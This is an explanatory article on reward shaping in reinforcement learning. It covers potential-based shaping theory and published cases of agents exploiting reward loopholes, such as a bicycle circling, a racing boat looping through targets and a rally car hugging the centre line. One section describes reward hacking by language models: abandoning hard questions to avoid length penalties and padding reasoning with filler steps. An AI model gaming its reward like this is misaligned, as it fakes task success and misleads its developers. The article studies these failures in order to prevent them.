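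The accounts differ on where the circles were. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* mentions small circles near the goal, while Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe the agent circling the goal at varying distances. The location hardly matters, because any closed loop on which the distance to the goal varies earns some reward on every lap. A circle centred exactly on the goal would earn nothing, since the distance would never change.

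The obvious way to fix this reward function is to subtract as much for each metre the agent moves away from the goal as it gives for each metre the agent moves closer. The agent then receives 20 − 20 = 0 for each lap and still receives 500 for the straight ride. Potential-based shaping, the standard way to make hints safe, generalises this idea.

*ELLA* (2021) guards against the same problem differently, and cites the bicycle example as its reason. An agent following an instruction in ordinary language gets a bonus for completing smaller tasks that the method classifies as relevant. It can earn the bonus for each smaller task only once per episode, so repeating the task earns nothing more. If the agent completes the whole instruction, the method subtracts the bonuses at the end, so success earns the same return as it would have without them. The agent keeps the bonuses from failed attempts,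 because that is when it most needs the help.

A penalty for undoing progress has to apply wherever the agent can undo it. *OVRL-V2* (2023) reports a loophole in a published reward function for agents that navigate to the place shown in an image. Within a certain radius of the goal, an agent earned reward for turning to face it. The agent lost reward if it turned away again inside the radius, but not if it did so outside. Agents learned to enter facing the wrong way, turn towards the goal for the reward, leave, turn around without penalty and re-enter. The reward function had improved performance on the task in earlier work, so its designers had some reason to trust it.

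A hint can also lead an agent to repeat an action while staying in one place. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* cites a football-playing robot that earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

### The racing boat

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent playing the boat-racing video game CoastRunners also went round in circles, although nobody at OpenAI had added a hint. Most people take the game's aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. For someone who is racing anyway, the targets work much like hints, because following the route leads to them. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems.

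The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it still scored higher than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20% higher than human players. Anyone who read only the benchmark scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do.

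OpenAI did not report a repaired version. It suggested that the agent could learn by imitating human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or that people could rate the agent's runs. It thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. It also considered training the agent on many similar games so that it would learn that the goal of a race is to finish, but warned that the agent might learn the wrong lessons too. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road, for example, might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

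A designer could instead add a large reward for finishing. How large it must be depends on how long the agent could keep collecting the hint. In the corridor, pacing forever was worth about 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, so entering the goal would have to be worth more than that. At 0.999, it would have to be worth more than about 500. Without discounting, an agent that can count its steps would still pace until time has almost run out, however large the reward for finishing.

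### Treating means as ends

Increasing the reward for the outcome does not help if the reward meant as a hint grows with it. Marklund and colleagues give an example in which this produces the worst possible behaviour. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. Their example shows that rewarding instrumental goals can do serious harm, even though an agent that values the same instrumental goals as a person might be expected to approach the task much as a person would.

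It has three states. The agent starts in a common state, where it earns 0. If it chooses to move, it has a small probability, ε, of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it reaches the instrumental goal, where it earns −1 per step. Moving from there takes it to the terminal goal, where it earns a large reward M, and then back to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues score a policy by its long-run average reward per step, and the best policy is to always move.

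Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. On average, a full cycle lasts 102 steps, and the agent spends 100 of them waiting in the common state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 per cycle. Suppose the proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 5 for each step, a twentieth of the reward at the terminal goal.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
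| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the instrumental goal and stay there | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the proxy stops at the instrumental goal and loses 1 per step under the true reward, which is the lowest average any policy can have. Going on to the terminal goal would earn it 100 once, followed by a long wait. The agent would still stop if the designer multiplied M by ten and kept the hint at a twentieth of M, because staying would then earn 50 per step under the proxy, while always moving would earn about 10.

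Their main theorem replaces the invented 5 with a more general error, a proxy that mixes the true reward with the value of each state. A state's value is the future reward an optimal agent can expect from it, relative to the average. The instrumental goal has a high value because M is one move away, even though its own reward is −1. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the share of value in the mixture, the best policy under the proxy earns a true average reward of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a share of just over 2% is enough.

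The example works because the agent can reach the rewarding state only rarely but can stay indefinitely in a promising state that has no value in itself. Marklund and colleagues find both features in a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key that would let it complete the level, which ended the game. The reward function gave it credit for being at the top of the ladder, so it climbed there and stayed.

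The experimenters used a reward function that a program had learned from human judgements, so nobody had written that hint. Marklund and colleagues explain how learning from such judgements can introduce one. When people compare two short pieces of behaviour, they tend to prefer the one that leaves the player better placed for what comes next. A common learning method treats this preference as a sign that the better position is rewarding in itself. In an idealised case, where people compare single steps from the same state and the data are unlimited, the learned reward is the value of each state plus a constant.

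Their theorem covers only the three-state example. They leave a more general result to future work, and expect that learned rewards in practice will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. So the 2% figure does not indicate how much error other tasks can tolerate.

### Hints in driving research

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications on driving. They were confident that 13 used reward shaping, and thought that another two arguably did. Among other things, the hints encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles, keep their distance from them, steer straight at all times or avoid changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably.

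Rewards that belong in the true objective can also discourage safe behaviour. A fuel penalty, for example, discourages a car from accelerating, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that a correctly weighted fuel penalty would be tiny compared with the penalty for a collision, so an agent that weighs the two should still make the best choice overall. By contrast, when an agent gives up safety to follow a hint, such as staying in the same lane, the designer gets nothing of value in exchange. Better optimisation can therefore earn more reward from a hint while lowering overall performance.

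Knox and colleagues closely examined eight publications that used reward shaping. None stated which of its rewards were hints and which expressed the true objective, and none discussed policy invariance or any other guarantee that the hints would do no harm. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of those mentioned an undesirable effect, which was that a racing car kept to the centre of the track.

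Knox and colleagues acknowledge that classifying a reward as a hint takes some judgement when a paper doesn't state its true objective. Their figures are also counts of hints rather than loopholes. Still, if a designer has not separated the hints from the objective, nobody can check whether the hints have changed which policies are best. Harmful hints can also look successful, because the agent learns faster and the designer may not notice that the best performance the agent can reach has fallen.

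### Rewarding outcomes and the case for exceptions

In their standard textbooks, Russell and Norvig (on artificial intelligence) and Sutton and Barto (on reinforcement learning) advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not the way they think the agent should achieve it. Knox and colleagues shorten the rule to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Sutton and Barto add that designers should put useful knowledge about how to do the task into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how good each state is.

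An advantage of the rule is that the designer need not know the best method. Randløv describes a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro that was close to expert strength by 1995. It played one opening position differently from the experts, and mathematical analysis showed that its strategy was better. A hint that rewarded the experts' opening would have discouraged that strategy. The program needed more than a million games to reach this level, more than anyone could play in a lifetime, which was possible because it played against itself.

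Practice is much more expensive for a car, and some tasks may be practically impossible to learn from the outcome alone. Knox and colleagues discuss a version of this argument about the penalty for collisions. If the penalty is severe, a beginner may correctly learn that staying parked is better than driving, and so never improve. Suppose arriving earns 10, crashing −1,000 and staying parked 0. A beginner that crashes on half its drives has an expected return of −495, so it does better by staying parked. If a crash costs only 5, the same beginner has an expected return of 2.5, so it drives and gets practice. But that mild penalty also makes driving better than parking for a car that crashes on nearly two-thirds of its drives, which is too dangerous to be on the road.

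Knox and colleagues would keep the severe penalty in the true reward function and treat the mild one as a temporary hint. Training starts with the mild penalty, and the designer raises it as the agent improves. Once it reaches its true size, the agent learns from the true reward alone. Starting with a policy that already drives fairly well could also solve the problem. They therefore accept exceptions to the textbook rule, but want designers to justify each one carefully and to write the hints separately from the objective.

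### Shaping terms for language models

Developers of large language models now face the same choice. When they train a model by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The reward often arrives only when the answer is complete, and may depend, for example, on whether a mathematical result is correct. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that the chance of finding a correct solution falls exponentially as the chain of reasoning gets longer. This is the same problem as in the example of the ten correct actions, but with many more actions.

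Researchers add reward terms for an answer's length, format, style, grammar and readability, and for step-by-step progress towards a solution. The term "reward shaping" is sometimes used for all of these, but not every one is a hint in the strict sense. Long answers take time and computing power, so a developer may want short ones for their own sake, and other software may need answers in a fixed format. Rewards for step-by-step progress are closer to the bicycle's reward for approaching its goal, at least where the developer cares only about the final answer.

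Yang and colleagues argue that every added reward term gives the policy something new that it could exploit, so rewards given only for the final result are harder to exploit. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a length penalty subtracts 0.001 per token. On a hard question, the model needs 900 tokens of reasoning to have an 80% chance of being right, so its expected return is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. Giving up at once earns almost 0. The developer added the penalty to reduce padding, but the model gets a higher return by abandoning hard questions like this one. One method in the survey, DAPO, penalises only length beyond a threshold, with larger penalties for larger overruns, which removes this incentive for any question that the model can answer within the threshold.

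Rewards for individual reasoning steps can create a loophole like the bicycle's loop. If a scoring model gives each step 0.9 and training adds up the scores, five steps total 4.5, and ten more steps of plausible filler raise the total to 13.5. According to the survey, Cheng and colleagues identified this kind of summing as a primary cause of reward hacking with step-by-step scores. They substantially reduced the problem by using the minimum of the future rewards instead of the sum. In the example, the minimum is 0.9 with or without the filler, so the filler adds no reward. A model could still write steps that look better than they are, and Yang and colleagues warn that models may learn to insert transition words and logical markers without doing the reasoning.

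Their claim about added terms is supported more by argument than by measurement, and it is too sweeping if it means that every term makes a new loophole possible, because a potential-based hint adds a term without changing which policies are best. The survey also points out that when only the final answer is rewarded, a model can earn full reward even if it reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers work on shaping terms and on ways to prevent their exploitation together.

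## Which shaping rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalised the fix for the bicycle that rode in circles. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they proved that a designer can add shaping rewards of one particular form to any reward function without changing which policies are optimal.

To use the rule, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Almost any function will do, although a useful one is higher in more promising states. The shaping reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

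F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the agent trains on its original reward plus F. With γ = 1, F is simply the change in potential. It works like height on a hillside: a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, whatever the route. The γ in the formula makes a similar argument work when later rewards count for less.

### Why every policy gains the same amount

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_T. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

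[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every later potential except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and all that remains of it is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the factor γᵀ drives the first term to zero. If the run ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which also removes the term. Either way, the shaping rewards total −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on the agent's actions.

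So every policy's expected return from s₀ changes by the same amount, and a policy that was ahead of another by 3 is still ahead by 3. If the starting state varies, the change is the average of −Φ over the starting states, which is also the same for all policies. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which matters because few learners reach the exact optimum.

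### The corridor with a potential

Let the potential Φ of each cell in the corridor be minus its distance from the goal, and let γ = 0.9. The agent starts beside the goal, where Φ = −1, and for now receives only the shaping reward. Entering the goal immediately earns 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1.

If the agent first steps away, it earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8. Stepping back earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1, or 0.99 after one step of discounting. The loop therefore earns 0.19, a gain similar to the one in the bicycle example, but it also delays the reward of 1 for entering the goal by two steps, which reduces that reward to 0.81. The total is 0.19 + 0.81 = 1.00, the same as entering at once. An agent that paces forever also earns 0.19 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 1.00.

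A loop can earn some shaping reward under this scheme, as it does here, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that a loop earns none.

Finishing and pacing earn the same shaping return, so any incentive to finish must come from the true reward. If the true reward is −1 per step, entering at once has a total return of −1 + 1 = 0, while looping once and then entering has −2.71 + 1 = −1.71. The difference of 1.71 is the discounted penalty for the extra steps.

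### Loopholes in the original reward survive

By the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves a ranking of behaviours whether it is good or bad. The corridor's original reward function, which gave 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 otherwise, ranked pacing above finishing. The table shows that reward function and the sound one with the same potential-based shaping added to each.

| Behaviour, starting beside the goal | −1 per step | −1 per step, shaped | +1 towards the goal | +1 towards the goal, shaped |
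|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Loop once, then enter | −2.71 | −1.71 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| Pace forever | −10 | −9 | 4.74 | 5.74 |

Under the flawed reward function, pacing forever earns 3.74 more than finishing, with or without the shaping. Multiplying every potential by 100 would add 100 to each return instead of 1, so the gap would not change.

Potential-based shaping therefore removes only the loopholes that come from badly formed hints. It would have prevented the bicycle's circles, because the hint alone caused them. In the boat race, the score ranked circling above finishing, so no potential could have made finishing the better choice. Müller and Kudenko (2025) similarly point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, in tasks with a goal, the incentive to end in the goal state must come from the original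 reward, because this kind of shaping cannot create it.

A well-chosen potential can even help an agent find a loophole sooner. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a state is its optimal value, the highest expected return available from there. But that value depends on the reward function, including any mistakes in it. Under the corridor's flawed reward, the cell beside the goal has an optimal value of 4.74, because the agent could pace there forever, while the goal has a value of 0. Using these values as potentials immediately steers the agent away from the goal, because entering it brings a shaping reward of −4.74.

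### Whether other hints can be safe

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and so does adding a potential-based term. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. According to their abstract, any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of the task).

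Suppose two equally long routes have the same start and end, and a hint adds 1 on the left-hand route and nothing on the right. No potential can produce this hint, because a potential-based reward would depend only on where the routes start and end. If the true reward is 0.5 higher on the right-hand route, the hint reverses the agent's choice. If it is 2 higher, the hint does no harm. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't rule out the harmful case. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the converse, that any hint that is not potential-based misleads the agent in some environment.

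Someone who knows the environment can choose from a wider range of harmless shaping rewards. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that every non-trivial environment allows some that don't fit their general potential-based form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the original theorem by describing every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies. Neither result contradicts Ng and colleagues, who asked which shaping rewards are safe in every environment.

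### Conditions on the potential

The cancelling depends on details that are easy to get wrong in practice. For example, *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes that the γ in the shaping reward must match the discount factor in the learner's own updates. A mismatch can create a new loophole. Suppose a designer gives each corridor cell a potential of −10 times its distance from the goal and uses γ = 0.9 in the formula, but the learner doesn't discount. Stepping away from the cell beside the goal earns a shaping reward of −8, and stepping back earns 11. The loop earns 3 in shaping reward and loses 2 in true reward, so the agent gains 1 per lap and does best by never finishing.

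For undiscounted tasks, Klassen's version of the proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state. This assumption fails in a corridor without a time limit, where an agent can pace forever. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, an agent starting in the cell beside the goal earns 1 in shaping reward by finishing, while the running total for pacing alternates between −1 and 0. The shaping therefore no longer adds the same total to every policy, although the difference favours finishing in this case.

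#### Potentials without limits

The potentials must also be bounded, or the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) may not shrink to zero as T grows. For example, suppose an endless corridor with γ = 0.9 has a potential of 1 in the first cell, and each later cell has 10/9 times the potential of the one before. The growth offsets the discounting, so every step outwards earns a shaping reward of 0. Standing still in the first cell earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 per step, a discounted total of −1, so the shaping favours walking outwards forever over standing still by 1. A task with finitely many states can't have this problem, because its potentials have a largest and a smallest value.

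#### Where episodes end

If an episode can end, the final state needs a potential of zero. Bahrpeyma credits this condition, which was not part of the original theorem, to a 2017 paper by Grześ. A recent preprint shows how easy the condition is to omit. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's scores for the agent's progress as potentials. It tests the theorem on a task with three states and γ = 0.9. Going forward twice reaches the final state and gives a reward of 1 on the second step, so the best return from the start is 0.9. The other action gives a reward of −0.1 and leads back to the start.

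One of their tests gave every state a potential of 1, which should have lowered the best return from 0.9 to −0.1. They report 0.71, which is the result if the final state keeps its potential of 1. The best policy stayed the same in this test and their other three, but that was partly luck. With a potential of −3 in every state, including the final one, finishing would return 1.47, while moving back and forth between the first two states forever would return 2.53. Setting the final potential to zero raises the return for finishing to 3.90, so finishing is again the better policy.

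A constant potential of −3 adds 0.3 to the reward at every step. If the agent also gets this bonus on the step that ends the episode, it collects more of the bonus by delaying the end.

#### Time limits

Training often cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Müller and Kudenko point out that the last state before the cut-off must then have zero potential as well. For example, an agent might have 100 steps and a goal 300 cells away, with no discounting. It can't reach the goal in time, but it could earn 60 by working where it stands. If the potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal, walking towards the goal earns 100 in shaping reward that the agent never has to give back, so it abandons the work. If the potential is zero at the cut-off, both behaviours receive 300 in total from shaping, and staying to work earns 60 more.

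### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

A potential defined only on states can't directly express advice about actions, such as "turn left here". In 2003, Wiewiora and colleagues extended the formula by giving each action in each state its own potential Φ(s, a). Shaping then lowers each action's value by that action's potential, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. If two actions are truly worth 5 and 4, and the designer gives the better one a potential of 3 and the other 0, their shaped values are 2 and 4. An agent that skips the correction chooses the worse action, because the recommended action had the larger potential subtracted from its value.

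Potentials can also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the sum still telescopes if each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

Hounwanou and colleagues' method breaks this pairing. Their language model divides a task into subgoals and scores progress towards the current one. When the agent completes a subgoal, their formula scores the state it reaches against the old subgoal on arrival, but against the new subgoal on departure. If that state scores 1 on the old subgoal and 0 on the new one, the two terms don't cancel, and the agent keeps a bonus for completing the subgoal. Their proof still relies on the sum telescoping. Scoring the arrival against the new subgoal would fix the problem.

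Similar trouble arises in the many algorithms that store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating those steps when the potential changes. If the software recalculates only the arrival potential, the terms no longer cancel. For example, if every non-final state's potential has since risen by 1, each stored step that doesn't end the episode gains an extra γ, which rewards the agent for putting off the end. If the software recalculates both potentials with the latest version, the formula is correct at that moment. However, the shaped rewards still change whenever the potential does, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the agent learns under those changes.

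In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) recalculate both potentials and say that the guarantee still holds as their potential changes. Bahrpeyma is more cautious, saying that invariance in the original task doesn't follow automatically when a potential depends on the learner itself, for instance on the contents of its replay buffer. This caution seems to apply to Müller and Kudenko's method, because their potential comes from images that the agent gathers. Any fixed version of the potential leaves the best policies unchanged, so the doubt is about training while the potential keeps changing.

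### Converting any hint into a potential

Designers often think of hints as plain rewards, such as 1 for every move to the right, and may not know how to express them as potentials. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert them automatically. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second set of value estimates, Φ(s, a), from the hint with its sign reversed, and uses them as changing, action-dependent potentials. They argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent doesn't need to add anything back to its task value estimates when it chooses actions.

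*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is wrong, because the agent has to correct for the current Φ, which doesn't stay at zero. Once the second set of estimates has settled, Φ(s, a) equals −hint + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the hint. Without the correction, the agent is therefore back to receiving the raw hint, along with any loophole it creates.

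The original experiments had not exposed the flaw because they used only good advice. In one, the agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid to the bottom right corner, and the advice gave a value of 1 to every move right or down. Behboudian and colleagues derived a corrected version that preserves the optimal policy, but in their experiments it no longer sped up learning, even with good advice.

### Fading hints out

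Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping. The agent learns separate estimates from the true reward and from the hint. It chooses actions using a weighted combination of the two, and the weight on the hint falls to zero as training proceeds. After that, only the true reward affects its choices, so the designer can use any hint. In their experiments, agents learned faster with good advice and still reached the optimal policy after misleading advice. The temporary mild collision penalty for beginner drivers relies on the same idea.

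Choosing when the hint should disappear is difficult. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule because it keeps bad advice for too long and may drop good advice too early. Forbes and colleagues add that the hint's weight should reach zero with enough training left for the agent to recover from a hint it has been exploiting. If the weight reaches zero after 1,000 episodes of a 1,200-episode run, the agent has 200 episodes to unlearn a bad habit. Even when the fading works perfectly, the agent ends up optimising the original reward function, including any loopholes in it.

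On Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues tested fading and two methods that take hints back later in the episode. The hint was an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents can exploit this bonus too, by seeking out risky situations, a behaviour researchers call "dancing with skulls". All three methods preserve the optimal policies, but none outperformed an agent that kept the bonus. Forbes and colleagues' own method did outperform that agent. It adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would change which action is better under the true reward, which it judges from the agent's own estimates. Bahrpeyma notes that the method's guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies.

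### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping has a simple interpretation for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the return that will follow from one action in one state. After each step, the learner corrects the relevant entry by a fraction of its error:

reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state) − (current Q-value).

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with potential-based shaping behaves the same as an unshaped learner with Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values. In the corridor, let γ = 0.9, with a reward of −1 per step and Φ equal to minus the distance. When the agent moves from three cells away to two, a shaped learner whose Q-values start at zero has an error of −1 + (0.9 × (−2) + 3) = 0.2. An unshaped learner whose Q-values start at the potentials has an error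 of −1 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−3), which is also 0.2.

Given the same experiences, the two learners keep making identical corrections, so their tables always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state and never affects which action has the highest Q-value. The result also holds for the usual rules for choosing actions, including those with some random exploration, because these rules depend only on differences between Q-values.

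A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is. Training gradually replaces that guess with evidence from the reward function, so the potential, good or bad, doesn't change what the agent learns in the end. Potential-based shaping is also a way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice to put useful knowledge into the initial estimates rather than into the reward.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks, which have no table of separate entries. The equivalence also does not extend to potentials that change during training.

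### Same optimum, different speed

Because a potential acts as a first guess, a poor one can waste a lot of training. Wiewiora discusses tasks in which the time an agent needs to first find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the Q-values start below their correct values. If they start high enough in a deterministic environment, the time grows only polynomially, because every untried action still looks promising.

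Even the ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent the exact optimal values as potentials in a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal. The best action in each state then had a shaped reward of zero, and every other action had a negative one. When all Q-values started at −1 or at 1, the agent had not learned the task reliably after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1, it had to try every action before it could tell which was best. Starting at −1, it tended to repeat whichever poor action it tried first, because untried actions looked worse. It learned quickly when the Q-values started at or very near zero.

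Shifting the potential of every non-final state by a constant to match the initial Q-values has no effect on the best policy in theory, but in experiments it improved learning, including with neural networks. Discounting can also penalise small improvements. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 50 to 50.5 earns 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005, so the agent at first treats progress as a slight loss.

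Müller and Kudenko's 2026 method uses the guarantee to make use of unreliable advice. A small vision-language model, which processes both images and text, compares pairs of images and judges which is closer to the goal. A second model learns potentials from these judgements. Errors in the judgements could become loopholes if the judgements were used directly as the reward, but when they are used to learn potentials, the errors mainly slow learning. The method accelerated learning in simulated robot tasks even though the small models made more mistakes than large ones would. The potentials stay below 0.9 while the goal is worth 1, so the step into the goal always gives a positive reward. Without that limit, the agent's first visits to the goal could discourage it from returning.

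A misleading potential may still dominate the agent's behaviour when training stops. Suppose the corridor's potential is +10 times the distance, which has the wrong sign, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per step. From the cell beside the goal, stepping away immediately earns 7, while entering the goal earns −11. Early in training the agent learns to walk away, which looks like exploiting a loophole. But stepping away, coming back and entering has a total return of −12.71, lower than the −11 for entering at once. The minimal-change test therefore indicates unfinished learning. The result would be the same without the shaping rewards, because they add −10 to both returns.

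## Why loopholes that only limit performance are hard to notice

The bicycle that rode in circles and the boat that never finished its race are examples of blatant loopholes, where the agent exploits the reward instead of doing the task. Knox and colleagues point out that loopholes can also be subtle, where the agent does the task but less well than it could, because doing it worse earns more reward. They add that subtle loopholes are harder to find by watching what an agent has learned.

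These loopholes are hard to notice partly because the observer has to know that better performance is possible. Anyone who knows that a race has a finish line can see that the boat isn't really racing, but only someone who knows that a faster lap is possible can see that a car takes three seconds too long. Designers often use reinforcement learning because they have no program that already does the task well, so they may have nothing better to compare the agent with.

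Training curves do little to reveal these loopholes. An untrained agent is usually so bad at the task that almost any learning improves its performance, by the designer's measure as well as by the reward. Both curves rise and then level off, just as they would if the agent had reached the best possible performance.

A small loss can also be hidden by ordinary variation between training runs, whereas one run is enough to reveal a bicycle that never reaches its destination. Suppose the lap times of agents trained with the same settings have a standard deviation of three seconds, and a designer trains three agents on each of two reward functions. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.4 seconds, so the designer could easily miss a real difference of three seconds.

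### A rally car that kept to the middle of the road

Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to drive in the video game World Rally Championship 6, using only the car's speed and the view from the front. A race result comes too late to teach the agent much, so they gave it a reward at every frame:

R = v(cos α − d)

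Here v is the speed, α is the angle between the car's heading and the road, and d is the distance from the middle of the road. An earlier reward function by other researchers used only speed and angle. In tests it didn't stop the car from sliding along the guard rail, because the rail is parallel to the road. Jaritz and colleagues therefore added the distance penalty.

After 140 million training steps on 29.6 km of track, the agents averaged 73 km/h, handled sharp turns and had learned to drift using the handbrake. They hit something about five times per kilometre, but even the best human players have collisions in this game. None of this behaviour looks like an exploit, although the agents did not take bends on the inside, as a good racing driver does. Jaritz and colleagues gave two reasons: the network lacks anticipation, and the agent always steers towards the centre of the track. Knox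 and colleagues classify this limitation as a learned loophole.

The formula can strongly favour the centre of the road. Suppose the car points along the road and the agent compares the rewards of two lines over the next few seconds. Driving in the middle earns v per frame. A line with d = 0.2 earns only 0.8 times its speed, so the car has to drive 25% faster on it to earn as much. Over a whole course without discounting, no gain in speed would be enough. As in the highway example, the speed term adds up to roughly the same total however fast the car drives, so only the penalty would distinguish the lines, and the centre line has none.

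Jaritz and colleagues also compared reward functions on a single track. Without the distance penalty, the car averaged 106.3 km/h and had 9.2 hits per kilometre. With it, the car averaged 91.4 km/h and had 2.3 hits per kilometre. The penalty cut hits by three-quarters and speed by 14%. The drop in speed doesn't measure how much the loophole limits performance, since the faster car drove much more roughly and didn't follow a clean racing line.

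They also tried penalising distance from the centre only when the car left the road. This left the agent free to use the full width, but this version performed worst of the three with a distance penalty. They suggest that a reward that stays constant across much of the road is harder to learn from. If so, penalising distance on the road helped the agent learn to drive but also kept it off the best line.

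### Three seconds a lap

Suppose a track has a racing line that takes 60 seconds and deviates from the centre by 4 units in total, and a centre line that takes 63 seconds with no deviation. The return for a lap is minus the lap time, minus a weight w times the deviation. The return is therefore −60 − 4w on the racing line and −63 on the centre line, so the agent gets a higher return on the centre line whenever w is above 0.75.

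| Weight w | Return on the racing line | Return on the centre line | Best lap time under the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | −63 | 60 seconds |
| 0.5 | −62 | −63 | 60 seconds |
| 1 | −64 | −63 | 63 seconds |

With w = 1, the agent is 5% slower than it could be on every lap. The designer sees lap times fall from perhaps 90 seconds to 63 and the car stop crashing. If the agent happened to find the racing line first, further training would make it three seconds slower per lap while increasing its return.

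A real track also has many lines between these two. Suppose a line with deviation D takes 60 + 3(1 − D/4)² seconds, which gives 63 at the centre and 60 on the racing line. The agent's best lap time is then 60 + (4/3)w² seconds, for w up to 1.5. A weight of 0.3 adds 0.12 seconds to the lap, 0.75 adds 0.75 seconds, and only 1.5 adds the full three. The behaviour changes gradually as the weight rises, so a designer who tries several weights has no obvious point at which to look for a problem.

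A reward function can use the centre line without this effect. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes the first agent to achieve superhuman lap times in the racing simulator Gran Turismo. The agent earned reward for progress along the centre line and a penalty for hitting walls. The centre line served only to measure progress, so the agent was not penalised for driving away from it. Penalties for distance from the line are still common. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024), a survey of racing with small model cars, includes one among its three shaped rewards.

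In *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021) rewarded simulated model cars for speed along a reference line and penalised them for distance from it. The average lap took 9.5 seconds when the reference was the centre line, and 8.5 seconds when it was the line that needs the least steering, which is usually close to the fastest.

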